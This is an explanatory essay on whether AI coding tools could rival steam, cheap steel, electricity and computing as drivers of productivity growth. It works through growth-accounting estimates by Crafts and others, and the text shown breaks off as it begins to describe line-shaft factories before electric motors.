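# AI coding productivity compared with steam, steel, electricity and Moore's Law

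## The comparison and how to measure it

AI coding tools are programs, built on large language models, that write and correct software from instructions in ordinary language. The most capable, coding agents, write, run and edit code over many steps, either alongside a developer or on their own. People in the software business and some economists now compare these tools with the technologies that remade earlier economies: the steam engine, cheap steel, electric power and the computer chip. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on arithmetic. If developers became more productive by some percentage every year for a decade or two, would the whole economy change as much as it did with steam or electricity, or would most of the gain stay inside one fairly small industry?

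Ivan Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Notion, compared AI to steam and steel in his December 2025 essay *Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds*. Zhao writes that buildings could go no higher than six or seven floors until they had steel frames, and that companies similarly buckle under their meetings and messages, a load AI could carry. He uses steam to show that large gains can come late. Mill owners at first replaced the waterwheel with a steam engine, changed nothing else and gained little. They gained much more when they moved away from the rivers and rebuilt their mills around the engine. Zhao thinks that most office work is still in the waterwheel phase and that programmers have got furthest beyond it, because their code and tools are in one place and tests show whether a program works. He estimates that one of Notion's founders, who now directs three or four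 coding agents at once, has become a "30-40× engineer".

That figure is an executive's impression of one colleague, and nobody measured it. Even if it is accurate, it describes only one engineer's improvement so far. It doesn't include the yearly rate of improvement or how much the economy gains when engineers like this one produce more, both of which are needed for a comparison with steam.

### General-purpose technologies

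Economists call inventions with this kind of reach "general-purpose technologies". Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them in 1995 as technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the industries using them. Steam power, for example, drove mills, then ships and railways. A better bread oven, by contrast, makes only bakers more productive (Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine).

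*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes the feedback loop that sets these technologies apart. Engine makers improve the engine, shipbuilders and others find new uses for it, and those uses make it worth improving the engine again. Researchers call the users' inventing "co-invention", and it is expensive. The paper cites research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell only after several years, and hospitals without a good local supply of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs after six years.

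Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology. The economic historian Brad DeLong is more certain. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (the letters stand for modern advanced machine-learning models), he calls AI the latest of these technologies and expects gains that are real but slow to arrive. Agrawal and colleagues proceed as if AI qualified, but they leave open whether it is a new general-purpose technology, a late stage of the computer revolution, or neither. They were writing about the AI behind search engines and news feeds rather than language models. A general-purpose technology can still add very little to growth in a given decade, so estimating the size of AI's effect requires other evidence.

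### Growth accounting

The usual tool is growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into parts with separate causes. It is used here to explain growth in labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked or per worker. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and equipment yield more than before. The second source is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, which economists calculate by subtracting from output growth what the growth of labour and capital can explain. In 1956 Moses Abramovitz, an early practitioner of growth accounting, called this remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

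The weights for the deduction come from shares of national income. If the owners of capital receive 30% of national income, then 1% more capital should raise output by about 0.3%. This assumes competitive markets, in which a machine earns its owner roughly what it adds to output.

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, extended this method so that one technology could stand apart from the rest of the economy. The equation that Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used for steam, electricity and computing comes to this, when rearranged to give growth in output per worker:

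**y = s·k + s′·k′ + γ·a + φ·a′ + σ**

Here y is the growth rate of labour productivity. The letter k stands for the growth of the new technology's capital per worker (steam engines, say), and s for the share of national income that goes to its owners; k′ and s′ are the same quantities for all other capital. The letter a is TFP growth in the industry that makes the technology. Its weight γ is that industry's output share, meaning its sales as a fraction of the economy's output, while a′ and φ cover everyone else. Last comes σ, the spillover: productivity gains in the industries that use the technology, beyond what they pay for it. The technology's own growth contribution is therefore

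**s·k + γ·a + σ**

or, in words, capital deepening plus progress in making the equipment plus spillovers. (In the tables Crafts multiplies income shares by the growth of the whole capital stock rather than the stock per worker, which makes little difference while the shares are small.)

In an invented example, the makers of a new machine sell goods worth 2% of the economy's output, and their TFP grows by 10% a year. That adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The machine's owners receive 3% of national income, and the number of machines per worker grows by 8% a year, which adds 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 points. With no spillovers, the machine contributes 0.44 points a year in total. If the makers' sales were only 0.2% of output and their TFP grew at the same rate, their part of the contribution would drop from 0.2 points to 0.02. Because each contribution is a share multiplied by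 a growth rate, even very fast progress in a very small industry adds little to national growth. Kishtainy gives this as one reason why steam did so little for British growth before 1830.

Spillovers are hard to measure because the income of a machine's owner reflects only what users pay for it. Any further gain to users shows up as TFP growth in their own industries, mixed in with every other cause of TFP growth there. Crafts had an estimate for electricity, only rough upper limits for steam and none for computers, and warned that better evidence on spillovers might change the conclusions. An argument that a technology mattered far more than its sales suggest has to rest on these spillovers.

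Growth contributions are also gross, meaning that they include the whole return on money invested in steam engines, even though some of that money would otherwise have earned a return in waterwheels. This overstates what an economy would have lost without the invention, but it does so for every technology, so the ranking may still hold. The treatment of quality is less consistent. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, counting a better machine at the same price as a price fall, but no such series exists for steam engines or early electrical equipment. Crafts estimated that this practice added nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's measured contribution. Without that addition, computing's lead over electricity before 1995 would shrink to roughly a tie.

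### One-time gains and sustained rates

A growth rate in the equation can last for three years or for thirty, and discussions of AI and productivity often fail to distinguish the two. Suppose a coding tool makes developers 30% more productive and firms take three years to adopt it fully. Productivity rises by about 9.1% a year during those three years, since 1.091³ is about 1.3. After that, developers remain permanently 30% more productive than before, but the tool adds nothing more to growth.

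Sustained growth compounds, so output growing at 6% a year doubles in 12 years, and at 26% a year it grows tenfold in a decade. Moore's Law describes the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, which is about 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade.

| Productivity gain | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% once, spread over 3 years | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
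| 6% every year | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 26% every year | 2 times | 10 times | about 100 times |
| 41% every year | 2.8 times | 32 times | about 1,000 times |

In the three-year column, the one-time gain is still ahead of the steady 6%, which does not overtake it until the fifth year. An observer with three years of data would see 9.1% a year in one case and 6% in the other, and might well expect the wrong one to produce the larger gain in the long run. Trials that compare developers with and without a tool have a related limit. They measure the size of a gain at one moment, so even a well-run trial cannot show whether another gain of the same size will follow next year.

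All the rates in the table apply to the activity that improves, here writing software, and not to the whole economy. Multiplying a rate by that activity's share of the economy gives its contribution to economic growth.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Whether gains last depends on what kind of invention produces them. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, sort inventions by whether their gains last and name each type after an example.

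The light bulb is an example of an invention that raises productivity once. Almost all work needs light, so cheap bulbs raised output a good deal as workplaces installed them, because people saw better and had fewer accidents. Growth was faster while the bulbs spread and returned to its earlier rate when every workplace had them, though output was permanently higher. An invention can therefore be widely used without being a lasting source of growth.

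The electric dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies. A dynamo turns mechanical energy into electricity, which wires can carry to a motor anywhere in a factory. Replacing the old belts and shafts saved energy, and that saving alone was a light-bulb gain. Firms then found they could lay out their factories differently, which brought another gain, and new products and processes brought more. Baily and colleagues treat the long boost from a general-purpose technology as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. The series continues as the core technology improves, because each fall in its price makes new uses worthwhile.

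The microscope affects research itself. The authors call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention", and also give the telescope, the printing press and the DNA sequencer as examples. These tools make discoveries easier, so new ideas of all kinds arrive faster, and growth in the wider economy can stay higher for as long as that continues.

A single coding assistant that saves developers a fixed fraction of their time raises productivity only once, however large the fraction. Sustained annual gains require the models to keep improving or firms to keep finding better ways to organise work around them, and preferably both. The more ambitious forecasts also assume that AI-written software will speed up research, including research on AI.

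Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their strongest evidence is that the core technology is improving. For instance, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Their evidence of wide adoption was the weakest, but it has since grown stronger. A spring 2026 revision by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which roughly 17% of American firms used AI of some kind in March 2026, up from about 9% in the earlier paper. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88% in November 2025, but its respondents come largely from big corporations. Whether AI aids research, as the microscope did, is harder to judge, and Baily and colleagues rely mostly on indirect signs such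 as patents and the questions scientists ask chatbots.

They also caution that today's trend in productivity growth already includes the effects of earlier computing, which may be fading. If older technologies were contributing half a percentage point less to annual growth, AI could add half a point and leave the published national growth rate unchanged.

### The yardstick

Steam, steel, electricity, chips and AI coding can be compared by how many percentage points each added to annual productivity growth. The comparison should also include how long after the invention that contribution came and how long it lasted.

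The delay has been long enough to matter. Steam's effect on British growth peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine, according to *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), a later study by Crafts. For computing, Baily and colleagues count about fifty years from the advances of the 1940s to the surge in productivity. Part of the delay comes from the small initial share and part from co-invention, which can even lower measured productivity at first. Agrawal and colleagues describe evidence of a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls after firms invest in information technology and rises only later, because the early effort goes into things the accounts do not record as assets, such as new ways of working.

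Language models are nine years old if we count from 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer design they run on. A small effect on the national figures at this age would be normal by the standard of steam or electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", expect its effects to take decades too. But the wait could be shorter this time. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for information technology, and Kishtainy expects AI to follow the quicker pattern.

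How long a technology boosts productivity growth can matter more than how large the boost is at its peak. A technology that adds one percentage point to annual growth in output per hour for ten years leaves output per hour about 10% higher than it would have been. One that adds half a point for thirty years leaves it 16% higher.

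## Steam power in Britain, 1760 to 1910

Steam engines were pumping water out of British mines before James Watt patented his improved version in 1769, and they later drove mills, locomotives and ships. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts estimated how much steam added to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1910 by adding up separate estimates for stationary engines, railways and steamships.

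### From horsepower to a growth contribution

For the capital-deepening part of the estimate, Crafts needed to know how fast the stock of steam engines grew. He had no quality-adjusted price, so he measured the stock in horsepower. The records have gaps, especially between 1800 and 1838, but he accepted their broad picture. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800, 165,000 in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1907.

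He then valued the engines at their cost per horsepower to work out what share of the country's capital they made up, and from that, what share of national income went to their owners. In 1870–1910 this income share was 2.2%, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two shows that capital deepening contributed 0.09 percentage points a year.

The TFP part is estimated from the fall in the cost of steam power. If the prices of coal, labour and equipment stay the same and power still gets 2% cheaper each year, its suppliers must be getting about 2% more from the same inputs each year. Crafts used the full annual cost of one horsepower in a textile mill in a region with cheap coal, such as Manchester, including fuel, labour, interest and depreciation. That cost was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 in 1850, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910.

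His calculation for 1870–1910 has five steps:

1. Adjust both costs for inflation. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The real cost therefore fell by about 1.7% a year, which is the rate of TFP growth in steam power.
2. Subtract to find the saving on each horsepower: £7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9 a year.
3. Multiply by the horsepower in use at the end of the period: £3.9 × 9.659 million = about £37.7 million.
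4. Divide by GDP, which gives 1.84%.
5. Spread this over 40 years, which gives about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Adding the 0.09 points from capital deepening brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14 points a year.

The third step overstates the saving from steam. Horsepower in use had grown almost sixfold since 1870, and some buyers wanted the extra power only because it had become cheap. They would not have paid £7.9 for it, so they did not save the full £3.9 on every unit. The calculation also applies the costs of one kind of mill to the whole country. American evidence gives some support for this, since the usual cost of a steam horsepower there fell by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s, much as it did in Lancashire over a slightly longer period.

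### The contribution by period

Crafts's 2003 working paper, an earlier version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, counted only stationary engines and railways. Their combined contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year in 1850–70 and fell to 0.21 in 1870–1910. The published version added steamships, which raised the two figures to 0.41 and 0.31.

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Engines and railways | Steamships | All steam |
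|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 | negligible | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Railways account for most of the jump after 1830, the year the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year over the next two decades, but railway profits were only 0.6% of national income, so this investment added just 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. In 1850–70 better operation of the railways added the same amount, because railway TFP grew by 3.5% a year and the industry's sales had reached 4% of GDP. After 1870 investment subsided and TFP growth slowed.

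Steamships partly made up the shortfall. Early ones burned so much coal that it took up cargo space, and even in 1870 steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. By the 1890s, engines that used less coal and lighter hulls made of cheap steel had brought the Far East within reach of British steamships.

Compounded over the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, the contributions in the last column raise output per worker by about 28%. This gain was large but slow, and steam was never the main source of British growth. In 1830–60, steam supplied roughly a quarter of labour productivity growth, which *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) puts at 1.1% a year.

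Two older studies had suggested that the early effects were small. Both used a measure called the "social saving", which is the extra cost of doing the same work without the invention. In an example from the economic historian Leunig, an invention that lets a million people buy something for $8 instead of $10 has a social saving of $2 million. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower, or about 0.003 percentage points a year over the 31 years since Watt's patent. Gary Hawke found in 1970 that railways in England and Wales saved £9.7 million in 1850, a little under 2% of Britain's GDP of £523 million. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, remarks that economists who knew these results should not have been surprised that national TFP grew slowly.

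### Eighty years after Watt

Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years, twice as long as for electricity in America. Water power was cheaper for much of that time, and in most of the textile industry, which later became one of steam's largest users, it stayed cheaper until the 1830s. Across the whole economy, steam matched water only in 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. According to *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, the historians von Tunzelmann and John Kanefsky both identified the price of coal as the critical factor in the use of steam engines.

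Coal mattered so much because early engines wasted it. The Newcomen engines that preceded Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Watt cut this to 12.5 pounds, but his engines still ran on low-pressure steam. Higher-pressure steam could do the same work with about 5 pounds, if engineers could build boilers strong enough to hold it safely.

Engineers in Cornwall developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive for the local tin mines. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mill owners did not copy them, because coal was cheap there, spinning mills needed very reliable power, and the Cornish design would have added fixed costs. High pressure made economic sense in the mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort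 into high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it worked so well. By the early twentieth century the best engines needed only 2 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower.

Steam power was expensive, so the stock of engines stayed small. In 1830 engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used hardly any. The small stock limited how much steam added to economic growth. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. Growth accounts weight that increase by engine owners' share of national income, which was 0.4% in the first period and 2.2% in the second. Capital deepening therefore added 0.02 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the first period and 0.09 in the second.

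Steam power also improved slowly by modern standards. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent to Moore's Law. Between 1800 and 1830 the price of a new engine rose slightly, from £56 to £60 per horsepower. Even in steam's best two decades, 1850–70, TFP in steam power grew by only 3.5% a year, a rate at which output from the same inputs doubles in about twenty years. The annual cost of a horsepower took 110 years to fall to a fifth of its 1800 level, while at the pace of Moore's Law the number of transistors on a chip grows fivefold in less than five years. A steady gain of 6% a year in software development would be far slower than Moore's Law but faster than anything steam engines achieved over a comparable period.

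### How firm are the estimates?

The data for 1800–30 are the weakest. Taken literally, they imply that TFP in steam power fell by 0.6% a year, because the cost of a horsepower stayed at £20.4 while other prices were falling. Crafts thought this unlikely. In the working paper he assumed no change, and in the published version he counted the Cornish coal savings as the period's only progress. He thought the most anyone could reasonably assume was 1.2% a year, the rate for 1830–50. Sales of steam power then equalled about 1.7% of GDP, so even that rate would have added only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth.

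A more basic objection is that growth contributions are gross, meaning they don't subtract what the same investment would have contributed elsewhere. Robert Fogel, who made the social saving famous with his study of American railways, therefore argued that a new technology should get no credit for capital deepening. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) lists capital deepening separately, so readers who agree with Fogel can leave it out. Steam's contribution then falls to 0.04 percentage points a year in 1830–50, 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. After 1850 this is about half the contribution with capital deepening included, but the peak is still in 1850–70.

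Crafts's totals could instead be too low, because they leave out spillovers. These were probably small before 1850. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Hawke found that railways had little influence on where industry was located, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into large manufacturing centres.

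Crafts also estimated an upper limit for steam's early spillovers. TFP in cotton textiles grew by about 2% a year in 1830–60, and the industry's output was about 10% of GDP. Crediting steam with all of that growth would add 0.2 percentage points a year. A second method, which credits steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, gives 0.22 points. Both figures are deliberately too high, since cotton mills had many other sources of improvement. Even with either figure added, steam's contribution remains below that of American computing before 1995.

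These limits cover only the years up to 1860, and the case for spillovers is stronger after that. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, had better valves that delivered smooth, continuous power. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg have argued that it helped manufacturers gather in cities and work on a larger scale. Steamships may have had a similar effect by making transport cheaper and allowing countries to specialise in what they produced best. Crafts agrees that spillovers were probably more important after 1850, but nobody has estimated their size convincingly.

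By a rough calculation, steam would have needed spillovers of nearly 0.3 points a year in 1850–70 to match American computing, which contributed about 0.68 points a year in 1974–90. British TFP grew by about 0.75% a year in 1831–73, and the estimates for 1850–70 already attribute 0.21 points of that to steam. Spillovers would therefore have to explain about half of the rest. That seems a lot for one technology, though the evidence does not rule it out. Such spillovers would also strengthen Crafts's finding about timing, because they would add most to growth after 1850.

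### A new method of invention

Crafts later stressed a different kind of effect, which no estimate for steam engines can capture. In his 2021 paper on AI, he argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was an advance of the microscope type, the "invention of a new method of invention". Kishtainy describes this method as a way to bridge the gap between scientific knowledge and useful products. It was an achievement of the whole period, and steam was only partly responsible for it. With high-pressure steam, for example, Cornish engineers experimented first, and the theory of heat later guided further improvements.

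Patents provide some evidence that invention became more widespread. In his 2020 paper, Crafts cites a study that ranks English patents from 1702 to 1841 by quality. Inventors had obtained half of the top 0.5% by 1794, but half of all patents came after 1823. The famous inventions came early, and a much larger number of modest improvements followed. After 1830, national TFP growth rose to an unprecedented 0.6% to 0.8% a year, and innovation did not fade as it had in earlier periods.

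If Crafts is right, the most important result of the Industrial Revolution was this lasting rise in the rate of innovation, most of which is not counted in steam's measured contribution to growth. He saw a possible parallel with AI. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) quotes him as expecting AI's effects to arrive sooner than steam's had, because modern economies have better science, spend more on research and have more developed capital markets to finance new technology.

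## Cheap steel after the Bessemer process

Steel, unlike steam power, is a material that other industries build with. In the late nineteenth century, steelmakers learned to produce it far more cheaply, and railways, shipyards and builders found new uses for it. Cheap code would be the same kind of change, because most software is also an input to something else.

Before the 1860s, ironworkers made tough metal by puddling, which meant stirring molten pig iron (the brittle, carbon-rich product of a blast furnace) by hand until most of the carbon had burned off. In *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question*, the Harvard economist Taussig (1915) describes this as strenuous work for skilled and powerful men. In 1856 Henry Bessemer found that he could blow air through the molten iron instead. The carbon in the iron served as the fuel, as Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 17* explains, and Robert Mushet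 soon worked out how to adjust the carbon content at the end of the process. A Bessemer converter finished a batch in minutes, and machinery did most of the puddlers' work. Open-hearth furnaces, which followed in the late 1860s, took hours and needed their own fuel but made better steel. A later version could also use ores containing phosphorus, which ordinary Bessemer converters could not.

### Prices and output

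An American mill charged $91.70 for a ton of steel rails in 1871 and $17.60 in 1898, according to Taussig's *Tariff History of the United States*. The price fell by an average of 5.9% a year, so a dollar bought about 6.3% more rail each year. The rate for Moore's Law, 41% a year, is more than six times as high.

| | American rails, per ton | English rails, per ton | American steel output, long tons | Rails as a share of that tonnage |
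|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | $91.70 | $57.70 | 73,000 | 47% |
| 1880 | $67.50 | $36.00 | 1.2 million | 69% |
| 1885 | $28.50 | $23.65 | 1.7 million | 56% |
| 1893 | $28.00 | $18.50 | 4.0 million | 28% |
| 1898 | $17.60 | $23.50 | 8.9 million | 22% |
| 1907 | $28.00 | $32.00 | 23.4 million | 16% |

Kimes Steel's *The ASCE Tee Rail*, a supplier's history of rails, puts the average price at about $166 in 1867, which would make the decline steeper, at 7% a year. But that price is probably in Civil War-era paper dollars, which were worth less than gold, while Taussig converted the prices of the 1870s to gold.

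Even 5.9% probably overstates how fast the technology improved. The 1898 price was unusually low because a cartel that had propped it up collapsed in 1897, and by 1899 the price was back to $28. American rails had also lost a price premium over English ones. In 1871, behind a tariff of $28 a ton, they cost $34 more than English rails, and in 1898 they cost almost $6 less. The English price fell by only 3.3% a year over the same period, and some of that was part of a general fall in prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) estimates that labour productivity in American steel grew by 3% a year between 1860 and 1900. The technology therefore probably improved by nearer 3% a year than 6%.

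Most of the fall in price also came early. The American price dropped 8% a year between 1871 and 1885, and after many ups and downs it was still about $28 in 1908.

Output grew much faster than prices fell. American mills made 20,000 long tons of steel in 1867 and 10.2 million in 1900, an increase of 21% a year, according to *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Part of this growth came from steel replacing wrought iron. American output of pig iron, the raw material for both, doubled each decade from 1860 to 1890, growing about 7% a year.

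### The direct contribution

No economic historian seems to have published an estimate of steel's total contribution to growth like the one Crafts made for steam. The nearest figures are in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), which splits American TFP growth among 38 industries, weighting each by its value added (its sales minus the materials it buys). In 1899–1909 primary metals made up 2.7% of the private economy's value added, and the industry's TFP grew by 2.6% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.07 percentage points a year, out of total TFP growth of 0.93%.

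These figures include copper and other metals as well as steel, and they begin after the large fall in rail prices. The evidence for earlier decades is only partial. Allen (1977), in *The Peculiar Productivity History of American Blast Furnaces, 1840–1913*, found that TFP in making pig iron hardly grew from 1840 to 1870, then rose quickly until 1890. Changes in the available ores explain much of that rise, so some of the gain in American steel came from favourable geology. Taussig describes the ore fields around Lake Superior, where in places steam shovels could scoop rich ore from just below the surface. Crafts and Woltjer warn that discovering natural resources can look like technical progress in growth accounts, because output rises while labour and capital stay the same.

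A rough upper limit for steel's contribution in 1871–98 is 0.16 points a year, assuming that steel's output share was 2.7% throughout and that its TFP grew as fast as rail prices fell, by 5.9% a year.

Both assumptions are generous. If mills had sold all their steel in 1900 at that year's rail price of $32.30, they would have earned about $330 million, less than 2% of an economy producing roughly $20 billion a year. The share was smaller in 1880. The fall in price also reflects cheaper ore, coke and transport as well as better steelmaking.

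The calculation excludes capital deepening, so the fair comparison is with steam figures that also exclude it. On that measure, British steam contributed 0.21 points a year in 1850–70 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. Steel's upper limit equals the later figure, and its 0.07-point estimate is less than half of it.

### What steel's users gained

Taussig's prices don't reflect how much more useful a ton of steel rail was than a ton of iron rail. Kimes Steel describes a trial at Chalk Farm in London, where a railway laid two steel rails opposite the best iron ones in May 1862. In August 1865 the steel rails were still in place, but traffic had worn out eight iron rails on both faces. If a steel rail cost twice as much as an iron one and lasted eight times as long, it would cost a quarter as much per year of service, ignoring interest. Steel rails also bore more weight, and Taussig writes that they allowed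 engines and cars to double and quadruple in size.

However, railways could switch each stretch of track from iron to steel only once, so the gain in durability was a one-time gain, like that from the light bulb. American Heritage reports that manufacturers stopped making wrought-iron rails in less than 20 years, after which railways had no more iron to replace.

Steel then spread to other uses, and rails fell from more than two-thirds of American steel by weight in 1880 to less than a quarter in 1898. (The true shares were somewhat higher, because steel loses weight in rolling.) The rest went into ships, bridges, wire, machinery, the frames of tall buildings and small things such as nails. The economist Sichel, who has traced nail prices back to 1695, shows how hard it is to separate steel's effect on prices from other causes. The real price of nails fell a great deal, but nail-making moved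 from workshops to factories, and from hand power to water, steam and electricity, as well as from iron to steel.

Crediting steel with all the TFP growth of its main users gives an upper limit on its spillovers, like the one Crafts set for steam. By Bakker and colleagues' figures, construction, railways, machinery, metal products and transport equipment together contributed 0.42 percentage points a year to American TFP growth in 1899–1909. Adding primary metals brings the total to 0.48 points, about half of all TFP growth in the private economy.

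That ceiling is much too high, because better management, electric power and many other things also helped these industries. Half of the total comes from construction, where TFP grew by 4.3% a year. Steel frames are an unlikely explanation, since TFP in construction then fell by 1.5% a year in 1909–19, when builders had as much steel as before. The six industries together contributed only 0.20 points in that decade. Spillovers from steel may well have exceeded its direct contribution, but these figures are too unstable to show by how much.

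### Could America have grown without it?

Robert Fogel's work on railways suggests that a widely used technology is not necessarily important. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he estimated what transport would have cost in 1890 if Americans had relied on wagons, rivers and a longer canal network. The extra cost came to only a few per cent of national income. He concluded that no single innovation was vital to economic growth in the nineteenth century, since people would have turned to the next best method and improved it.

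This argument is very strong for the Bessemer converter. The open-hearth furnace arrived about twelve years later and eventually replaced it, so without Bessemer the world would have had cheap steel somewhat later. The argument is weaker for steel itself. Railways had managed with iron rails for decades, but iron could not carry the heaviest trains, and neither stone nor timber could frame a tall, slender building. Losing steel would have mattered more than losing one process for making it, though growth would not have stopped.

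Fogel's method may also miss part of the gain. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) compared manufacturing in American counties as the railway network reached them, and estimated much larger gains than earlier studies. Their estimate is larger because it allows for markets that work badly. If a factory uses too few workers or too little material, perhaps because its owner cannot borrow, one more dollar of inputs produces more than a dollar of output. Railways helped such factories expand, and the economy gained the difference. A social saving leaves out this gain because it counts only the cheaper transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the same could be true of any widely used technology, so it may be true of steel, but their estimate is for railways alone.

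### A general-purpose technology?

Steel clearly meets two parts of the definition. Many industries used it, and some of them invented things that depended on it, such as the skyscraper and the heavy locomotive. Steel also had a feedback loop of the kind that Agrawal and colleagues describe, because steel rails made transport cheaper, which in turn made steel cheaper. Ore from Lake Superior sometimes travelled a thousand miles or more to reach Pennsylvania's coal, and Taussig remarks that the history of the American iron trade after 1870 was in large part a history of transport.

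Steel's continuing improvement is more doubtful. Rail prices stopped falling steadily after about fifteen years. Bessen calculates that steelmakers' output per hour rose more than 100-fold between 1860 and 2011, but that is only about 3% a year. Robert Gordon, an economist and historian of American growth, does not include steel in his four clusters of great inventions, which are electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, and entertainment and communications. Steel is perhaps best described as a borderline case, because cheap steel made many separate one-time gains possible but its own progress was modest after the first rush.

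### When buyers have enough

Rising productivity lowered the price of steel, and for a long time the lower price added jobs in the industry, as it did in cotton cloth and cars. Bessen explains this by how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If an industry's productivity rises by 1% and competition makes producers pass the saving on to buyers, the price falls by about 1%. With an elasticity of 3, buyers then want 3% more, and the industry needs about 2% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.2, they want only 0.2% more, and it needs 0.8% fewer. Employment grows when the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

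| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The elasticity fell because people value some uses more than others. When cloth was expensive, a family bought it only for the clothes it needed most. As the price fell, families bought more, such as a second set of clothes and later curtains, until most of the uses anyone cared about were covered. Further price cuts then added few sales. American steelworks and rolling mills employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011.

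Bessen calls these elasticities very rough. His model leaves out substitutes and new products, and imports also cut steel employment after 1982. Still, the model tracks the rise and fall of employment in all three industries well, even though car-making jobs peaked nearly a century after textile jobs.

The elasticity also affects how much a cheaper input adds to economic growth. Between 1871 and 1898, American steel output rose about 120-fold while the price of rails fell by four-fifths. At rail prices, the value of that output rose about 23-fold, so each further percentage point of TFP growth in the industry added more to national growth. This increase stopped in the twentieth century, when primary metals' share of value added slipped from 2.7% around 1900 to 2.4% in the 1930s, although the industry's TFP was still growing by about 2% a year.

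Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, applies this history to programmers and expects their numbers to keep growing as long as customers want more and better software. If that demand were satisfied, spending on software would shrink as a share of the economy, and even rapid gains in coding productivity would add less to national growth each year.

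## Electricity in American factories, 1899 to 1929

Electricity's spillovers came from what manufacturers did with their factories once they had electric motors. Economists have only upper limits for the spillovers from steam and steel, but they could estimate those from electricity because some American industries installed motors faster than others, and they could check whether productivity also picked up more in those industries. The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, but even the lowest is larger than the gains from making electricity and electrical machinery more efficiently.

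### From one engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical steam-powered factory of the 1880s, in which a single engine drove every machine. The engine turned a metal "line shaft", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts connected the line shaft to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of small oilers to lubricate it, which the machine operators filled by hand.

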